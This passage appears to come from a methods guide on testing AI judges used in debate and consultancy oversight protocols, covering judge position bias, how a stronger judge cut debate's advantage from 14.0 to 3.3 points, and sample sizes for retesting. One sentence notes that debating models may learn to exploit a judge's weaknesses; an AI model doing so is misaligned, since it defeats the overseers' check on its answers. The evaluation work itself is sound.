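Results for one judge may not hold for a closely related one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no net position bias, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.125. The researchers predicted that three reasoning models would all stay below 0.05, but only one did.

Updating the judge can also change how much a protocol helps. Elasky and colleagues gave the same stored code debates and consultancies to a stronger judge from the same family. The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, mainly because the stronger judge did better than the original without a critic. A designer who had chosen debate for the original judge might decide that the critic was no longer worth using.

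The designer should therefore repeat the test whenever the judge model, its prompt or the layout of its input changes. This takes fairly little work because the stored arguments can be reused, which also allows a paired comparison between the old and new judges. If the speakers change, the new speakers need to write new arguments, because they may have learned to exploit a weakness in the judge that the old arguments didn't test.

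A smaller set of perhaps 200 questions can be a quick check between full tests. If 20 per cent are discordant, it can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) cautions that finding no significant difference on 200 questions establishes very little. A large change on the small set is a good reason to stop using the new judge until it passes the full test, but the absence of one is not enough to approve it.
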